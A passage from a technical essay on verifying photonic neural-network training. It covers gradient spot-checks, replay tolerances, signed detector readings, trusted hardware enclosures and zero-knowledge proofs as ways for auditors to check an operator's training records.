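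The true values would fall on a grid only if the operator restricted the numbers that go into the calculation. Demirkiran and colleagues simulated training with whole numbers of different lengths, using high-precision weights for the updates. The image classifier ResNet50 reached 75.8% accuracy with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 75.1% with 6-bit numbers, but only 59.7% with 5 bits and 42.2% with 4. The language model BERT-Large, which they only fine-tuned, lost little even at 4 bits. *Mirage* (2023) proposes a photonic training chip based on the same remainder arithmetic. Such hardware might eventually give auditors exact results, but it would calculate gradients as products of whole numbers instead of measuring them from interfering light.

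### A random-direction test of the gradient

Freivalds' check can verify gradients on the lithium niobate core because each layer's gradients are the product of a matrix of errors and a matrix of signals. For a 16 × 16 layer and 200 examples, the check takes 6,656 multiplications, compared with 51,200 to recompute the gradients. On a mesh, the gradient depends on the light at each phase shifter inside the chip, so the auditor cannot check it as a single matrix product. The auditor can instead nudge all the phase shifters at once, extending the earlier test of a single one, and compare the change in loss with the change the gradients predict.

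No published work appears to propose this test for auditing photonic hardware, so the procedure and the figures below are a proposal and calculations.

1. The operator commits to the training examples, the phase settings and the gradient before updating the network.
2. The auditor randomly assigns a plus or minus sign to every phase shifter.
3. The operator moves each phase by a small amount h in the direction of its sign, runs the examples forward and records the loss. The operator then moves each phase by h the other way from its original setting and runs the same examples again.
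4. The auditor subtracts the second loss from the first and divides by 2h. The result should equal the sum of the committed gradients, each multiplied by its sign.

For three phase shifters with gradients of −0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 and signs of plus, minus and plus, the predicted slope is −0.30 − 0.10 + 0.05 = −0.35. If h is 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, the first loss should be 0.035 lower than the second. If the operator had falsified a sum power and recorded the first gradient as +0.20, the predicted first loss would instead be 0.015 higher than the second.

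The closest precedent is a training method from *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal, 2026), which fine-tuned a simulated photonic network with 1,796 adjustable parameters by shifting all of them in random directions and comparing two forward passes. Two passes give a crude estimate of so many gradients, but an auditor only needs to check whether the committed gradients fit the results of those passes.

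The test becomes less sensitive as the number of phase shifters grows. The Stanford network had 36 by the standard count. If each gradient has an independent error of 0.016, the predicted slope has an error of about 0.10, and a random error of 0.001 in each loss adds very little. With a tolerance of three times that error, or 0.29, the auditor would nearly always detect the gradient that was wrong by 0.50. With 4,096 phase shifters and the same gradient errors, the prediction would be uncertain by about 1.0, and the auditor could not distinguish the false value from noise. Shifting only 16 phase shifters at a time would reduce this uncertainty, but each test would have just a 0.4% chance of including the false one.

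An entirely invented gradient is much easier to catch. If true and invented gradients both have a typical size of 0.1, a test with one random direction would miss the forgery about 26% of the time, and a test with five would miss it about 0.1% of the time, whatever the number of phase shifters. The test would catch the operator described earlier who chose sum powers to match a forbidden dataset. It would also reveal a large error in the scale factor. But if the operator added only a tenth of the forbidden gradient to the real one, the difference for the 36 phase shifters would typically be about 0.06, well within the tolerance. Such additions could build up over many steps.

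A pass shows that the committed gradient matches, within the tolerance, how the loss responds on that chip with those settings and examples. The auditor must trust the output detectors, the light that encodes the examples and the heaters that shift the phases, but does not need a chip model or have to trust the optical taps.

The output readings are the weakest point, because an operator who knows the signs can calculate the loss difference that the false gradient predicts and report two losses that fit. The auditor therefore needs to measure the outputs independently or receive them from detectors that the operator cannot control. This is easier than securing the taps, because a 64-channel mesh has 64 outputs at its edge and thousands of taps inside. A chip that uses the all-analog update may have no recorded gradient to test. With plain gradient descent, however, an auditor who could read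 the settings before and after a step could calculate the gradient from the change.

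## Replaying sampled steps and setting the tolerance

Replay compares the readings one at a time, instead of combining every gradient into one number as the random-direction test does. The auditor chooses a committed step, loads its recorded settings, sends in light that matches the recorded input, and compares each new tap reading with the recorded one. The required tolerance depends on whether the auditor repeats the step on the same chip, a second chip or a chip model.

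Each optical replay should start from the recorded settings and cover only one step. A digital auditor can rerun thousands of steps in a row and compare the end results, but on a photonic chip the errors would build up. For example, the earlier budget gives a combined uncertainty of 0.016 for the strong gradient. If the replayed gradient were off by that much in the same direction at every step, with a step size of 0.1 and no correction, the phase would be wrong by 3.2 radians after 2,000 steps, or about half a cycle.

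### On the same chip

Most of the errors in the uncertainty budget cancel when the auditor replays a step on the original chip. A tap that reads 5% high will read 5% high both times, and neighboring heaters at the same settings will shift the phase by the same amount each time. Only detector noise and short-term drift remain. Calculated from the budget, the typical difference between two honestly reported readings is about 0.003 for the −0.30 gradient and about 0.0055 for a gradient near zero.

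The auditor would have to correct for changes in the laser. On the Stockholm chip, the total detected power varied by 0.6% between repeats, and Li and colleagues removed this variation by dividing each output by the total. Without this correction, a 0.6% change in power would move the −0.30 gradient by about 0.002. Li and colleagues also measured one fixed configuration 76 times during their experiments to check for drift, and an auditor could do the same between replays.

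Drift becomes a problem if the auditor waits too long to replay a step. *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes* (2026) cites experiments in which uncontrolled drift substantially degraded a processor's stability. If a phase drifts by 0.1 degrees an hour, the rate assumed earlier for planning tests, a near-zero gradient changes by about 0.0005 an hour. After ten hours, that change is as large as the random difference between two readings. The auditor should therefore replay a step on the day the operator recorded it, if possible.

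When a replay on the same chip matches the record, the auditor learns only that the chip produces this reading under these conditions. If a tap registers half the light it should, the same error will appear in the record and the replay, and the two will match. The auditor has to rely on the calibration tests to find out whether the reading is right.

### On a second chip

With a second chip, the auditor would not have to rely on the operator's hardware, but the two chips would have different fabrication errors. In the earlier example of an MZI set to 60 degrees, a 3-degree difference in offset would reduce the slope of the loss by 7%, and a large mesh contains thousands of such differences.

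Training makes the mismatch worse, as Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, found in simulations of a small network that uses pairs of photons. Suppose that one set of uncorrected settings gives an average squared error of L on chips of the same design, and that training on one chip can remove a fraction f of it. For small fabrication errors, they show that

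error on the training chip ≈ (1 − f)L, and error on another chip ≈ (1 + f)L.

Settings trained on one chip correct for that chip's flaws, so a chip with different flaws does worse with them than with the uncorrected settings. In one set of simulations, the trained chip had an error of about one part in a million, while other chips had an average error of 13%.

This suggests that a second chip would be least useful late in training. By then the network is nearly right on the original chip, so the adjoint signal is weak and the gradients are small. On the second chip, the same settings give wrong outputs, which produce a strong adjoint signal and large gradients, so an honest record would look false.

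Accuracy on a task is a poor substitute for comparing gradients, because two chips can give the same answers while transforming the light quite differently. Bashir and colleagues also trained their simulated network to classify banknotes as genuine or forged. As they increased the fabrication errors, the average match between the real and the designed circuit fell from about 99% to between 27% and 37%, depending on the training method. At the largest errors they tested, networks trained with one method still classified 93.7% of the banknotes correctly on chips that were not used in training.

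An auditor could adapt the recorded settings to the second chip, but would then be replaying different settings, and a correction that restores accuracy need not restore the gradients. In *LCAP*, Gao and Zheng (2026) simulated handwritten-digit recognition on 30 chips, each with three layers of 64 channels. With identical settings, the chips averaged 80.4% accuracy, and the worst reached 60.2%. A shared correction learned from 80 other simulated chips raised the average to 92.7%. Sending 32 test patterns through each chip and adjusting its settings based on the results raised it to 93.4%.

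The operator could also train the network to tolerate fabrication differences from the start, as *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) proposes. In the simulations by Bashir and colleagues, that method reduced the 13% error on other chips to 10%, and averaging over many simulated chips during training reduced it to 8.5%. Either error would still require a very wide tolerance.

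Some hardware avoids the problem by sending the weights in with the data. Xi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters*, encode the input and the weights as different frequencies in one signal. A device that responds to the square of the signal performs the multiplications by mixing these frequencies. The team ran the same network, with the same weights and no retuning, on an optical device, an electronic mixer and a device that uses sound waves. In classifying images of four kinds of clothing, the three achieved accuracies of 97.6%, 98.4% and 98.2% respectively. The optical device's answers matched those of a numerical calculation for 497 of 500 images.

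An auditor could replay such a network on separate hardware, perhaps even of a different kind. However, Xi and colleagues trained the weights on a computer and tested only the finished network. That network picks the highest of four scores, and its choice can stay correct despite errors that would be obvious in a gradient. Their calculation also had to include the distortion from the optical modulator, so the auditor would still need some knowledge of the particular device. These results do not apply to the meshes that train by in-situ gradient measurement, which store their weights as phases in the chip.

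### On a chip model

With a chip model, the auditor can replay steps without the operator's cooperation. Developers want such models too. *Digital twin optical computing system* (2026) argues that optical computing depends too much on access to physical devices, which limits offline design and reproducible benchmarking. It proposes working on a simulated counterpart, or digital twin, instead.

A model can predict gradients only if it predicts phases well, and the Stockholm results are encouraging. Li and colleagues fitted their model using only output powers, with light in one input at a time, and then tested its phase predictions by interference on the chip. The average error was 0.029 radians (1.7 degrees) for blocks of three channels and 0.088 radians (5 degrees) for blocks of ten. If the fields at a phase shifter inside the mesh had errors of 5 degrees, the model would predict about 0.026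 for a gradient whose true value is zero. With the operator's own measurement error included, an honest operator's gradient would differ from the model's by about 0.03 there, roughly five times the difference expected when the step is replayed on the same chip.

Replays should light several inputs together, as training does, because a replay that lights one input at a time and compares output powers could pass a chip with the wrong settings. In the experiment, Li and colleagues programmed ten random four-channel matrices by matching output powers alone. The powers matched almost perfectly, but only one of the ten matrices had phases close to the target.

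Other evidence is less encouraging. Ranjan and colleagues trained a digital twin of their photonic network to 97.45% accuracy, but accuracy was 94.49% after they copied the settings to a simulated chip with realistic flaws and fine-tuned them there. *TRON* (2026) reports a significant gap when software-trained settings were loaded directly onto a physical optical network. *In situ fine-tuning of in silico trained Optical Neural Networks* (2025) notes that small discrepancies can grow as they pass through the layers, which is another reason to replay each layer from its recorded inputs.

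*Tutorial* (2025), a guide to building optical networks from devices that shape a beam in open space, reports the result closest to an auditor's problem. The researchers tried to train a network with two digital twins, one based on a physical model and the other on measurements of how the system transmits light. Both attempts ran into difficulty, and the researchers suspect that stray reflections made the computed gradients differ too much from the experimental ones. A chip may be easier to model than a table of lenses and mirrors, but no one appears to have compared a chip model's gradients with measured ones in a large mesh.

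The table summarizes the three options. The differences are calculated for the −0.30 gradient.

| Replay on | What the auditor relies on | Typical honest difference | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chip | The operator's hardware, soon after the step | About 0.003 | Errors that repeat, such as a misread tap |
| A second chip | Two chips that respond alike | Unknown, and possibly as large as the gradient | Anything smaller than the difference between the chips |
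| A chip model | An accurate model that the auditor fitted or checked | About 0.016, or 0.03 for a gradient near zero | Anything smaller than the model's own error |

### Recording how numbers round

Auditors of digital training face a milder version of this problem. Graphics processors (GPUs) that add the same numbers in different orders get slightly different last digits, and these differences grow over many steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh address this by calculating with more digits than necessary and then rounding.

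Rounding usually erases the difference, but not when the two values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to three decimal places, for example, the trainer's 0.12349999 becomes 0.123 and the auditor's 0.12350001 becomes 0.124. To prevent this, the trainer records which way it rounded whenever a value lies near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way, so the two agree exactly. In tests on three types of GPU, Srivastava and colleagues reproduced the training of an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

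Disputes are easy to settle when training can be reproduced exactly. Both parties hash their checkpoints into a tree. If the roots differ, they repeatedly halve the range of checkpoints to find the first one whose hashes differ. A judge then has to rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

The method requires rounding steps larger than a known limit on how far two processors can differ, but noise in an optical reading has no firm limit. The operator could round gradients in steps of 0.022, four times the typical difference between two near-zero readings on the same chip. Recorded rounding decisions would then resolve most of the borderline cases that made rounding fail in the earlier comparison with digital gradients. But if the noise follows a bell curve, about one pair of readings in 16,000 would still differ by more than a whole step. In a mesh with 4,096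 phase shifters, that is about one failure per layer for every four training examples.

Copying the decisions would also give the operator more freedom than it gives a digital trainer. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, a rounding decision changes a value by about one part in ten million. A decision between two steps 0.022 apart changes the −0.30 gradient by 7%, and the auditor would have to trust the operator's record of that decision. Srivastava and colleagues' method removes rounding differences very effectively but does not seem suitable for noise this large.

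### A tolerance based on honest replays

The OVIG system by Su and colleagues accepts that honest replays will differ and measures by how much. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before the audited training starts, someone trustworthy runs a short stretch of honest training and saves the network at regular intervals.
2. Ten types of GPU replay each interval. At the end, each GPU calculates the gradient for the replayed network and for the saved one, using the same batch of data.
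3. For each entry of the gradient, the system notes the largest difference between the two. It then sorts these differences and records their size at fixed percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th.
4. It multiplies these values by a safety factor of three. In an audit, an interval passes only if its own differences stay below this boundary at every percentile.

Su and colleagues use percentiles because a single total can hide a large change in a few entries. They also apply percentiles to relative differences, to check small gradients separately.

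Honest training rarely failed the check. In tests on language, image-classification and image-generation models, a boundary calibrated on 100 steps rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps, even without the safety factor. With the safety factor, boundaries reused for other datasets, input lengths, trained layers and GPUs had an average rejection rate of 0.055%. The worst case was 1.1%, when a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems was applied to general instructions.

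OVIG caught every attempt at four kinds of shortcut: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating with fewer digits, and altering the input data. On average, the resulting differences exceeded the boundary by factors of about 700 to more than 2 million. Su and colleagues also simulated an adversary who knew the boundary and tried to change particular predictions while staying inside it. The adversary never succeeded against OVIG, but without a check it succeeded in 86% of cases on a language model with 4 billion parameters and in every case on two other models.

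In a run of a million steps, auditing 5% of the 2,000-step intervals added a modest 14.3% to the computation, with five parties repeating the checks. Saving the network only every 2,000 steps reduced storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. These figures exclude calibration. Su and colleagues warn that the boundary may become invalid after a substantial change to the model, training method, software or hardware. The system assumes honest calibration, an honest majority among the checkers and a provider that responds to financial penalties. It does not keep the training data private from the checkers.

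Measuring the tolerance seems to suit optics better than trying to remove the noise, but OVIG's large safety margins will not carry over. Suppose an operator drops one of ten equal parts of a batch, and the gradients of the parts vary by about as much as their average. This shortcut would typically change the −0.30 gradient by 0.033. If the step is replayed on a chip model, the difference for honest work is 0.016 and the safety factor raises the boundary to 0.048, so the shortcut passes. If the step is replayed on the same chip, the boundary is about 0.01 and the shortcut fails, but it exceeds the boundary by a factor of only about three. In the digital tests, the same shortcut exceeded the boundary by a factor of at least 1,000.

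The auditor should also calibrate the tolerance on the audited chip alone. Su and colleagues calibrate on many GPUs because any of them may perform the replay, but a tolerance calibrated on many photonic chips would include all their fabrication differences and be far too wide. The auditor should supervise the calibration measurements, since the operator benefits from a wide tolerance.

In OVIG, honest differences are largest early in training, so a boundary set from the first steps is cautious for the rest of the run. On a mesh, they can instead be largest late in training. By the budget's figures, the random error grows as the forward and adjoint fields come into phase, which happened late in training on the Stanford chip. A photonic boundary therefore needs honest replays from late in training, or from settings that resemble it.

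### How many steps to replay

The earlier formula for random inspections also applies to replay. If 1% of the steps are false and the auditor recognizes any false step it checks, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run, so it is about the same for 100 false steps among 10,000 as for 10,000 among a million.

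A single false step is much harder to find. If one step among 1,000 is false, replaying 300 steps finds it 30% of the time, and the auditor would have to replay 950 to reach 95%. How much this matters depends on how far a few false steps can change the model. In an experiment without any checks, Su and colleagues altered 100 steps of a 10,000-step run for each prediction they wanted to change, and all ten changes succeeded. The image classifier's top-1 accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the usual performance tests would probably have missed the changes.

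The auditor can catch large falsehoods without sampling, by replaying every step on a chip model. Following light through every MZI of a 64-channel mesh takes about 32,000 multiplications per pass, so a computer doing 100 billion multiplications a second could replay the 30 million passes in the earlier example in about ten seconds. That run contains about 41 billion gradients, so the tolerance must be wide to avoid false alarms. If the errors follow a bell curve, a tolerance of 0.21, seven times the model's typical error of 0.03, would give an honest run about a 10% chance of producing any alarm. The false sum power in the earlier example changed a gradient from −0.30 to +0.20, and that difference of 0.50 would stand out even if it occurred once.

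Sampling on the real chip is meant to catch smaller falsehoods, which are harder to distinguish from honest error. If the auditor recognizes only half of the false steps it checks, 300 checks will catch at least one 78% of the time instead of 95%. Getting back to 95% takes about 600 checks.

An honest operator can also fail a check. At a false rejection rate of 0.433% per step, 300 honest checks have a 73% chance of producing at least one failure. The auditor cannot resolve this by replaying the failed step repeatedly. Averaging the replays reduces their noise but not the noise in the operator's recorded reading, so an honest outlier in the record remains an outlier.

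The auditor can instead accuse the operator only when the number of failures reaches a set limit. An honest operator would average about 1.3 failures in 300 checks and would have six or more only 0.2% of the time. But a limit of six gives the auditor only a 26% chance of detecting an operator with 1% false steps. Raising the number of checks to 1,500 and the limit to 15 restores the chance of detection to 94%, with a 0.3% chance of accusing an honest operator. These calculations assume that failures are independent, which they won't be if a warm afternoon affects many steps together.

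On the Stanford chip, a step took almost two minutes, so 1,500 replays would take about 46 hours. Even with faster detectors, the chip cannot train while it replays old steps, so the operator will want to know in advance how long the audit will take.

### Errors too small to notice in one step

Replaying many steps can reveal a bias that is invisible in any one of them. Let σ be the random error in the difference between a recorded reading and its replay. If a bias pushes the gradient the same way at every step by a tenth of σ, no single comparison will show it. But the average over n steps has a random error of only σ/√n. The bias reaches three times this error when

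0.1σ = 3σ/√n, so √n = 30 and n = 900.

An honest record would exceed that threshold in the same direction about once in 700 audits. On the Stanford chip, 900 replays would take about 28 hours.

This calculation assumes the auditor knows the direction of the bias, meaning which phase shifters it pushes and by what relative amounts. An auditor who suspects the operator used a particular forbidden dataset could find the direction by calculating that dataset's gradient. Without a specific suspicion, the auditor has to look for a bias in any direction, which takes far more steps.

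With 10,000 parameters, the auditor can average the difference for each parameter, divide each average by its random error, square the results and add them up. In an honest run, the total is about 10,000 and typically varies by √(2 × 10,000), or about 141. A bias with a total size of 0.1σ across all the parameters adds n/100 to the total after n steps. It would take about 42,000 steps to add 424, which is three times the normal variation. At the Stanford chip's speed, those steps would take almost eight weeks.

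Many runs are shorter than that. In a run of 10,000 steps, the auditor could replay every step and still miss a bias in an unknown direction if its total size was below 0.21σ. In a known direction, the limit would be 0.03σ.

Such biases can have large effects. With a σ of 0.003 and a step size of 0.1, a bias of a tenth of σ on a single phase shifter moves its phase by 0.00003 radians per step. Over 10,000 steps this adds up to 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, if nothing corrects it. Later gradients would probably reverse part of the change, because training tends to correct settings that increase the loss. They would reverse less of a change that barely affects the loss on the declared data.

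These limits assume that the replay is unbiased, but a replay on a chip model is not. If the model predicts a gradient 0.016 too high, the average difference settles at 0.016 plus whatever bias the operator introduced. More replays measure that sum more precisely but cannot separate its parts. On the Stockholm chip, the model's error was about nine times the random error of a reading. By calculation, the combined error of one comparison is about 9.06 times the random error, and averaging infinitely many comparisons would reduce it only to 9 times. Some of the model's error may change sign as training moves the settings, and that part would average out. Any part that stays the same hides a bias of similar size, however many steps the auditor replays.

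Drift sets a lower limit on the same chip. If a phase always drifts by 0.1 degrees in the same direction between the original step and its replay, the two readings of a near-zero gradient differ by about 0.0005 on average. This is as large as the bias in the 900-step example, about a tenth of the random difference between two such readings. An auditor who finds a small persistent difference should therefore repeat the replays at different delays. If the difference grows with the delay, drift is the likely cause, but a constant difference needs another explanation.

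### Noise and claims about the final model

Random choices are common in digital training too, but an auditor can regenerate them from the operator's seed. Noise in an optical detector has no seed, so nobody can regenerate it or prove afterwards what it was.

An operator who honestly trains twice on the same chip, with the same data and starting settings, will therefore get two different networks. Suppose each gradient has a random error of 0.0023, the figure for a single reading of the −0.30 gradient on the same chip, and the step size is 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the random errors would typically move a phase by 0.023 radians, or 1.3 degrees, if training did not correct them. A complete and honest record shows only how the operator arrived at one of many slightly different possible networks.

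A dishonest operator could pass off choices as noise. Even if every reading were within the tolerance and every digital calculation were correct, the auditor would still not know whether chance alone selected the final network. The replay evidence supports the claim that the declared data and procedure could have produced this network on this chip, within a stated tolerance, but not the stronger claim that nothing else influenced the result. An operator who says that a network contains no trace of certain data, or no hidden behavior, is making the stronger claim.

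It is still unclear how much influence an attacker could have while staying within an optical tolerance. When Su and colleagues compared verification methods on the language model, 64% of attacks succeeded against a method that let through targeted changes of about a tenth of full strength. None succeeded against two methods that limited the changes to a ten-thousandth or less. The same-chip boundary of 0.01 is about 3% of the −0.30 gradient, which is between those limits, although the two scales are only roughly comparable. An experiment on a real chip could measure how much a network can change while every step stays within the tolerance.

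The auditor can ask the operator to reduce noise by taking ten readings at each phase shifter and recording all of them. The random error of their average is about a third of a single reading's, so the random part of the tolerance can be cut to about a third as well. Optical training would take longer and the record would be ten times as large, so this may be worthwhile only for runs where the stronger claim matters.

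## Protecting the readings when the operator holds the instrument

An operator could simulate or slightly alter the readings and still commit its record on time, get every digital calculation right and keep every number within the replay tolerance. To confirm that the readings are unaltered measurements of light, the auditor needs something at the instrument that the operator does not control.

### From light to record

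In the Stanford experiment by Pai and colleagues, a reading passed through several pieces of equipment before anyone stored it. The camera above the chip collected light through a microscope for a millisecond and sent the image over an Ethernet cable to the laboratory computer. Software there compared it with an earlier baseline image and calculated the powers. An operator could replace the reading at any of these points:

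| Where the reading is | How the operator could replace it |
|---|---|
| Light in the mesh | Send in light that encodes other data |
| Light between tap and detector | Shine a different light on the detector |
| Voltage from the detector | Disconnect the detector and feed in a voltage from a signal generator |
| Digital value leaving the converter | Substitute another value on the cable |
| Computer memory | Overwrite the value with a simulated one |
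| Stored record | Edit the file before committing it |

An operator could presumably replace the light by putting a small infrared display in front of a camera like the Stanford one. That camera registered any infrared light that reached it, and stray reflections left streaks in its images until the team blocked them with pieces of paper. Detectors built into the chip would be much harder to fool, because each would need its own false light source.

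A commitment protects a reading only once it is stored. Each remedy below starts protecting the reading at an earlier point, but the operator can still replace anything before that point.

### Readings signed at the converter

A device makes a digital signature by using a secret key to compute a short code from a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code belongs to that data and was made with the secret key. If the converter that turns detector voltages into numbers also signed them, the operator could no longer change a reading on the cable, in memory or in the record without the auditor noticing. The auditor would have to trust the manufacturer that installed the key and assume that nobody had extracted it.

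Trade meters raise the same problem, because the seller often owns the meter that determines the customer's bill. German metering law covers charging stations for electric cars, and SMA's *Verifying the Charge Data* gives customers a procedure for checking the bill:

1. Before charging, the customer copies or photographs the public key on the charger's display.
2. The customer starts the session, and the display shows the time and the starting meter value.
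3. After the session, the customer uses the public key and checking software to verify the signed record, which shows whether the billed values are the measured ones.

Open Charge Alliance's *Signed Meter Values (Eichrecht paper)* (2025) sets out a standard way to send signed values from the charging station to the operator's management system, so the operator can handle the data but can't alter it unnoticed. The meter also needs an outside check. ChargePoint's *Conformity* describes a certificate that lists checksums for the legally relevant software. The customer can look up the installed software's checksum on the charger, and every signed record includes the software version. The owner must also keep the calibration valid.

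Most of this could transfer to a photonic chip. An independent laboratory could examine the converter design, certify its software and publish its key. The number of readings is manageable because the converter could hash all the readings from a training step and sign the result once. A run of 10,000 steps would then need 10,000 signatures per device.

A converter that signs its readings would sign whatever voltage it received. If the operator fed in a voltage corresponding to a sum power of 1.01 instead of 0.01, the false reading would carry a valid signature. The detector and converter therefore need to share a package that is difficult to open. Meters that sign their readings are in commercial use. The closest photonic example described so far is the NEUROPULS plan to sign an accelerator's outputs, but that plan does not cover tap readings.

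### Attested software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that keeps other software on the same machine from reading or changing what runs inside it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a TEE has loaded. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each stage of the software, then signs the combined result with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

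A TEE could run the program that turns raw readings into powers, calculates the gradients and writes the record. This would address a weakness of the Stanford setup, where the same computer held the measured and simulated values for every step. An operator could not change the code to store the simulated value in place of the measured one without changing the program's hash.

The hash has to cover everything that affects the result. Gloria Z notes that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system found many vulnerabilities in settings that the attestation left out. On a photonic chip, for example, if the hash did not include the calibration file, the operator could double every power reading from one tap while running the approved program.

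TEEs are the most readily available of these remedies, and cloud companies already sell access to them. They are less convincing when the operator owns the machine. Gloria Z thinks a state trying to evade a treaty could extract a chip's key relatively easily by tapping the connections inside a computer. Anyone who obtained the key, or could certify a new one, could produce valid reports without using the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise judge that TEEs are quick to deploy but probably not secure against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted physical access.

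The protection also begins only when the reading reaches the processor. Extending it to the converter would require giving the converter its own key and an encrypted link. Some graphics processors already connect to a TEE in this way, so this seems feasible. The detector would still be outside the protection.

### A sealed enclosure around the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the chip and sign claims about what the chip did. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key. The proposal, known as FlexHEG, concerns digital chips, so applying it to photonic chips is an inference.

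A photonic version could enclose the mesh, the detectors, the converters and the modulators that encode data as light. The operator would supply power, cooling, steady laser light and digital data. The guarantee processor could hash the incoming data, pass it to the modulators and sign the resulting readings. If the enclosure resisted tampering, the signature would link the readings to the declared data as well as to the chip, which a signing converter alone cannot do.

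Petrie and Aarne recommend placing the guarantee processor directly in the path of data entering and leaving the chip, because an attacker may find it easier to fake readings that a device receives through a side connection. In a photonic system, the control computer should therefore receive its readings only through the guarantee processor, so that the operator cannot train with one set of readings and show the auditor another.

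Cooling is one of the main difficulties with enclosing a digital AI chip, but it may be easier with a photonic one. By calculation, 4,096 heaters like those on the Stockholm chip would give off about 5 watts if each held a phase of half a cycle. Lasers and electronics would add to that, and the temperature would have to stay steady. Repairs could be more of a problem, since opening the enclosure to replace a faulty detector would erase the key and might require a new calibration.

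Companies already sell small cryptographic processors in enclosures that meet the highest level of the US security standard, but nobody appears to have built a complete FlexHEG system for AI chips. Petrie and Aarne set a target of 2027 for large-scale deployment. They also estimate that chips with the system built in would displace others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Ansari classifies such designs as "requires R&D" and points out that a single enclosure is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure.

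Ansari argues that such hardware should provide clear evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections aim to do, but need not make tampering impossible. That seems enough for an audit of past training, because the auditor can reject readings from any enclosure that someone has opened. This approach assumes that the seals work, but Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated.

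### Copying data close to the sensor

Inspectors at nuclear sites also have to decide how far to trust instruments that belong to the operator. According to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, they normally rely on measurements that are fully independent of the operator's, but sometimes it makes sense to share the operator's data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, has listed secure ways of doing this among its research goals. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed one with the European Commission, which runs its own nuclear inspections. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, describe how it works:

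1. Someone installs a box about the size of a pack of cards in the operator's cable, close to the sensor.
2. The original signal passes straight through, even if the box loses power. The box senses a copy, and its circuits prevent it from sending anything back into the cable.
3. The box adds the time to each block of copied data, signs and encrypts it, and sends it to the inspector's computer.
4. Between blocks of data, the box sends regular messages to confirm that it is working.

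The box does not interpret the data, so its design is simple and it can work with many kinds of sensor. On a photonic system, it could sit between the converter and the control computer. The auditor would then receive the readings before the operator's software could alter them, and the operator would know that a faulty box could not disrupt training. The hardware would have to be much faster than the prototype, which copied data from serial cables, because a 64-channel mesh produces about 25 kilobytes of tap readings per training example per layer.

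The prototype could not detect that someone had unplugged the operator's cable, so an operator under audit could bypass the box while it continued to report that it was working. The inspector also has to trust the sensor. After testing the prototype, the developers ran a field trial at a British nuclear site in 2015, so the method is fairly mature for slow instruments.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies a similar idea to whole data centers. It assumes that two rival states will never trust the same complex chip. Glass splitters copy the light in the network cables that enter and leave a group of AI servers. A device trusted by the auditor then hashes the copied data and sends out only the hashes. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, the operator supplies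 the data behind them, and isolated computers inside the facility repeat the work. Each side uses its own computers, and no result leaves unless their outputs agree.

Both sides can inspect a splitter because it can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together. The electronics behind it are harder to trust, since even a network tap needs a complex digital processor to turn the light into bits. Cankaya therefore has the operator recompute every hash the auditor's device sends, to make sure the device sends nothing else.

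This design would suit the digital parts of photonic training, but the readings are a problem. Cankaya wants the isolated computers to be able to reproduce the outgoing traffic from the incoming traffic, and nobody can recompute the noise in an optical reading. If the last 4 bits of each 16-bit reading are noise, the tap readings from one layer contain about 6 kilobytes of unpredictable data per training example. An operator could hide other information in those bits or adjust them to steer the training.

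Network taps are ordinary commercial equipment, but the complete design still needs engineering and security tests. For example, nobody has yet built the filter Cankaya wants, which would remove hidden signals from network traffic using only fixed circuits.

### What a zero-knowledge proof covers

For a photonic training step, the operator might use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows readings and labels that match the published hashes, and that the declared arithmetic turns them into the committed new settings. The auditor would not see the readings, labels or settings, and would not have to trust the operator's computer.

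*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a plan for doing this with large digital training runs. The developer commits to the procedure, the data and the starting weights, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. When the auditor selects a step, the developer runs it again and gives the intermediate numbers to the proof program as secret inputs. The program confirms that they match the hashes and checks a random sample of the operations. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the entries is about 1 in 10²⁰.

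Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training. The riskiest of the thirteen open problems they list is proving backpropagation in zero knowledge for a network of at least a million parameters, which nobody has done. The plan also requires digital training to give exactly the same bits when repeated.

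The photonic version could meet that requirement by treating the readings as recorded inputs, but then the proof would not establish where they came from. An operator who changed the sum power from 0.01 to 1.01 could still prove that it calculated the resulting gradient correctly. The auditor could also ask for a proof that the readings are close to a chip model's predictions. That would rule out this crude forgery, but readings simulated with the same model would pass more easily than real ones.

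Digital training has a similar problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that, without an independent witness, a developer could fabricate consistent commitments for computations it never ran. As the witness, they propose a device that monitors network traffic between machines, preferably one the auditor owns. In a photonic system, the device would have to monitor the light.

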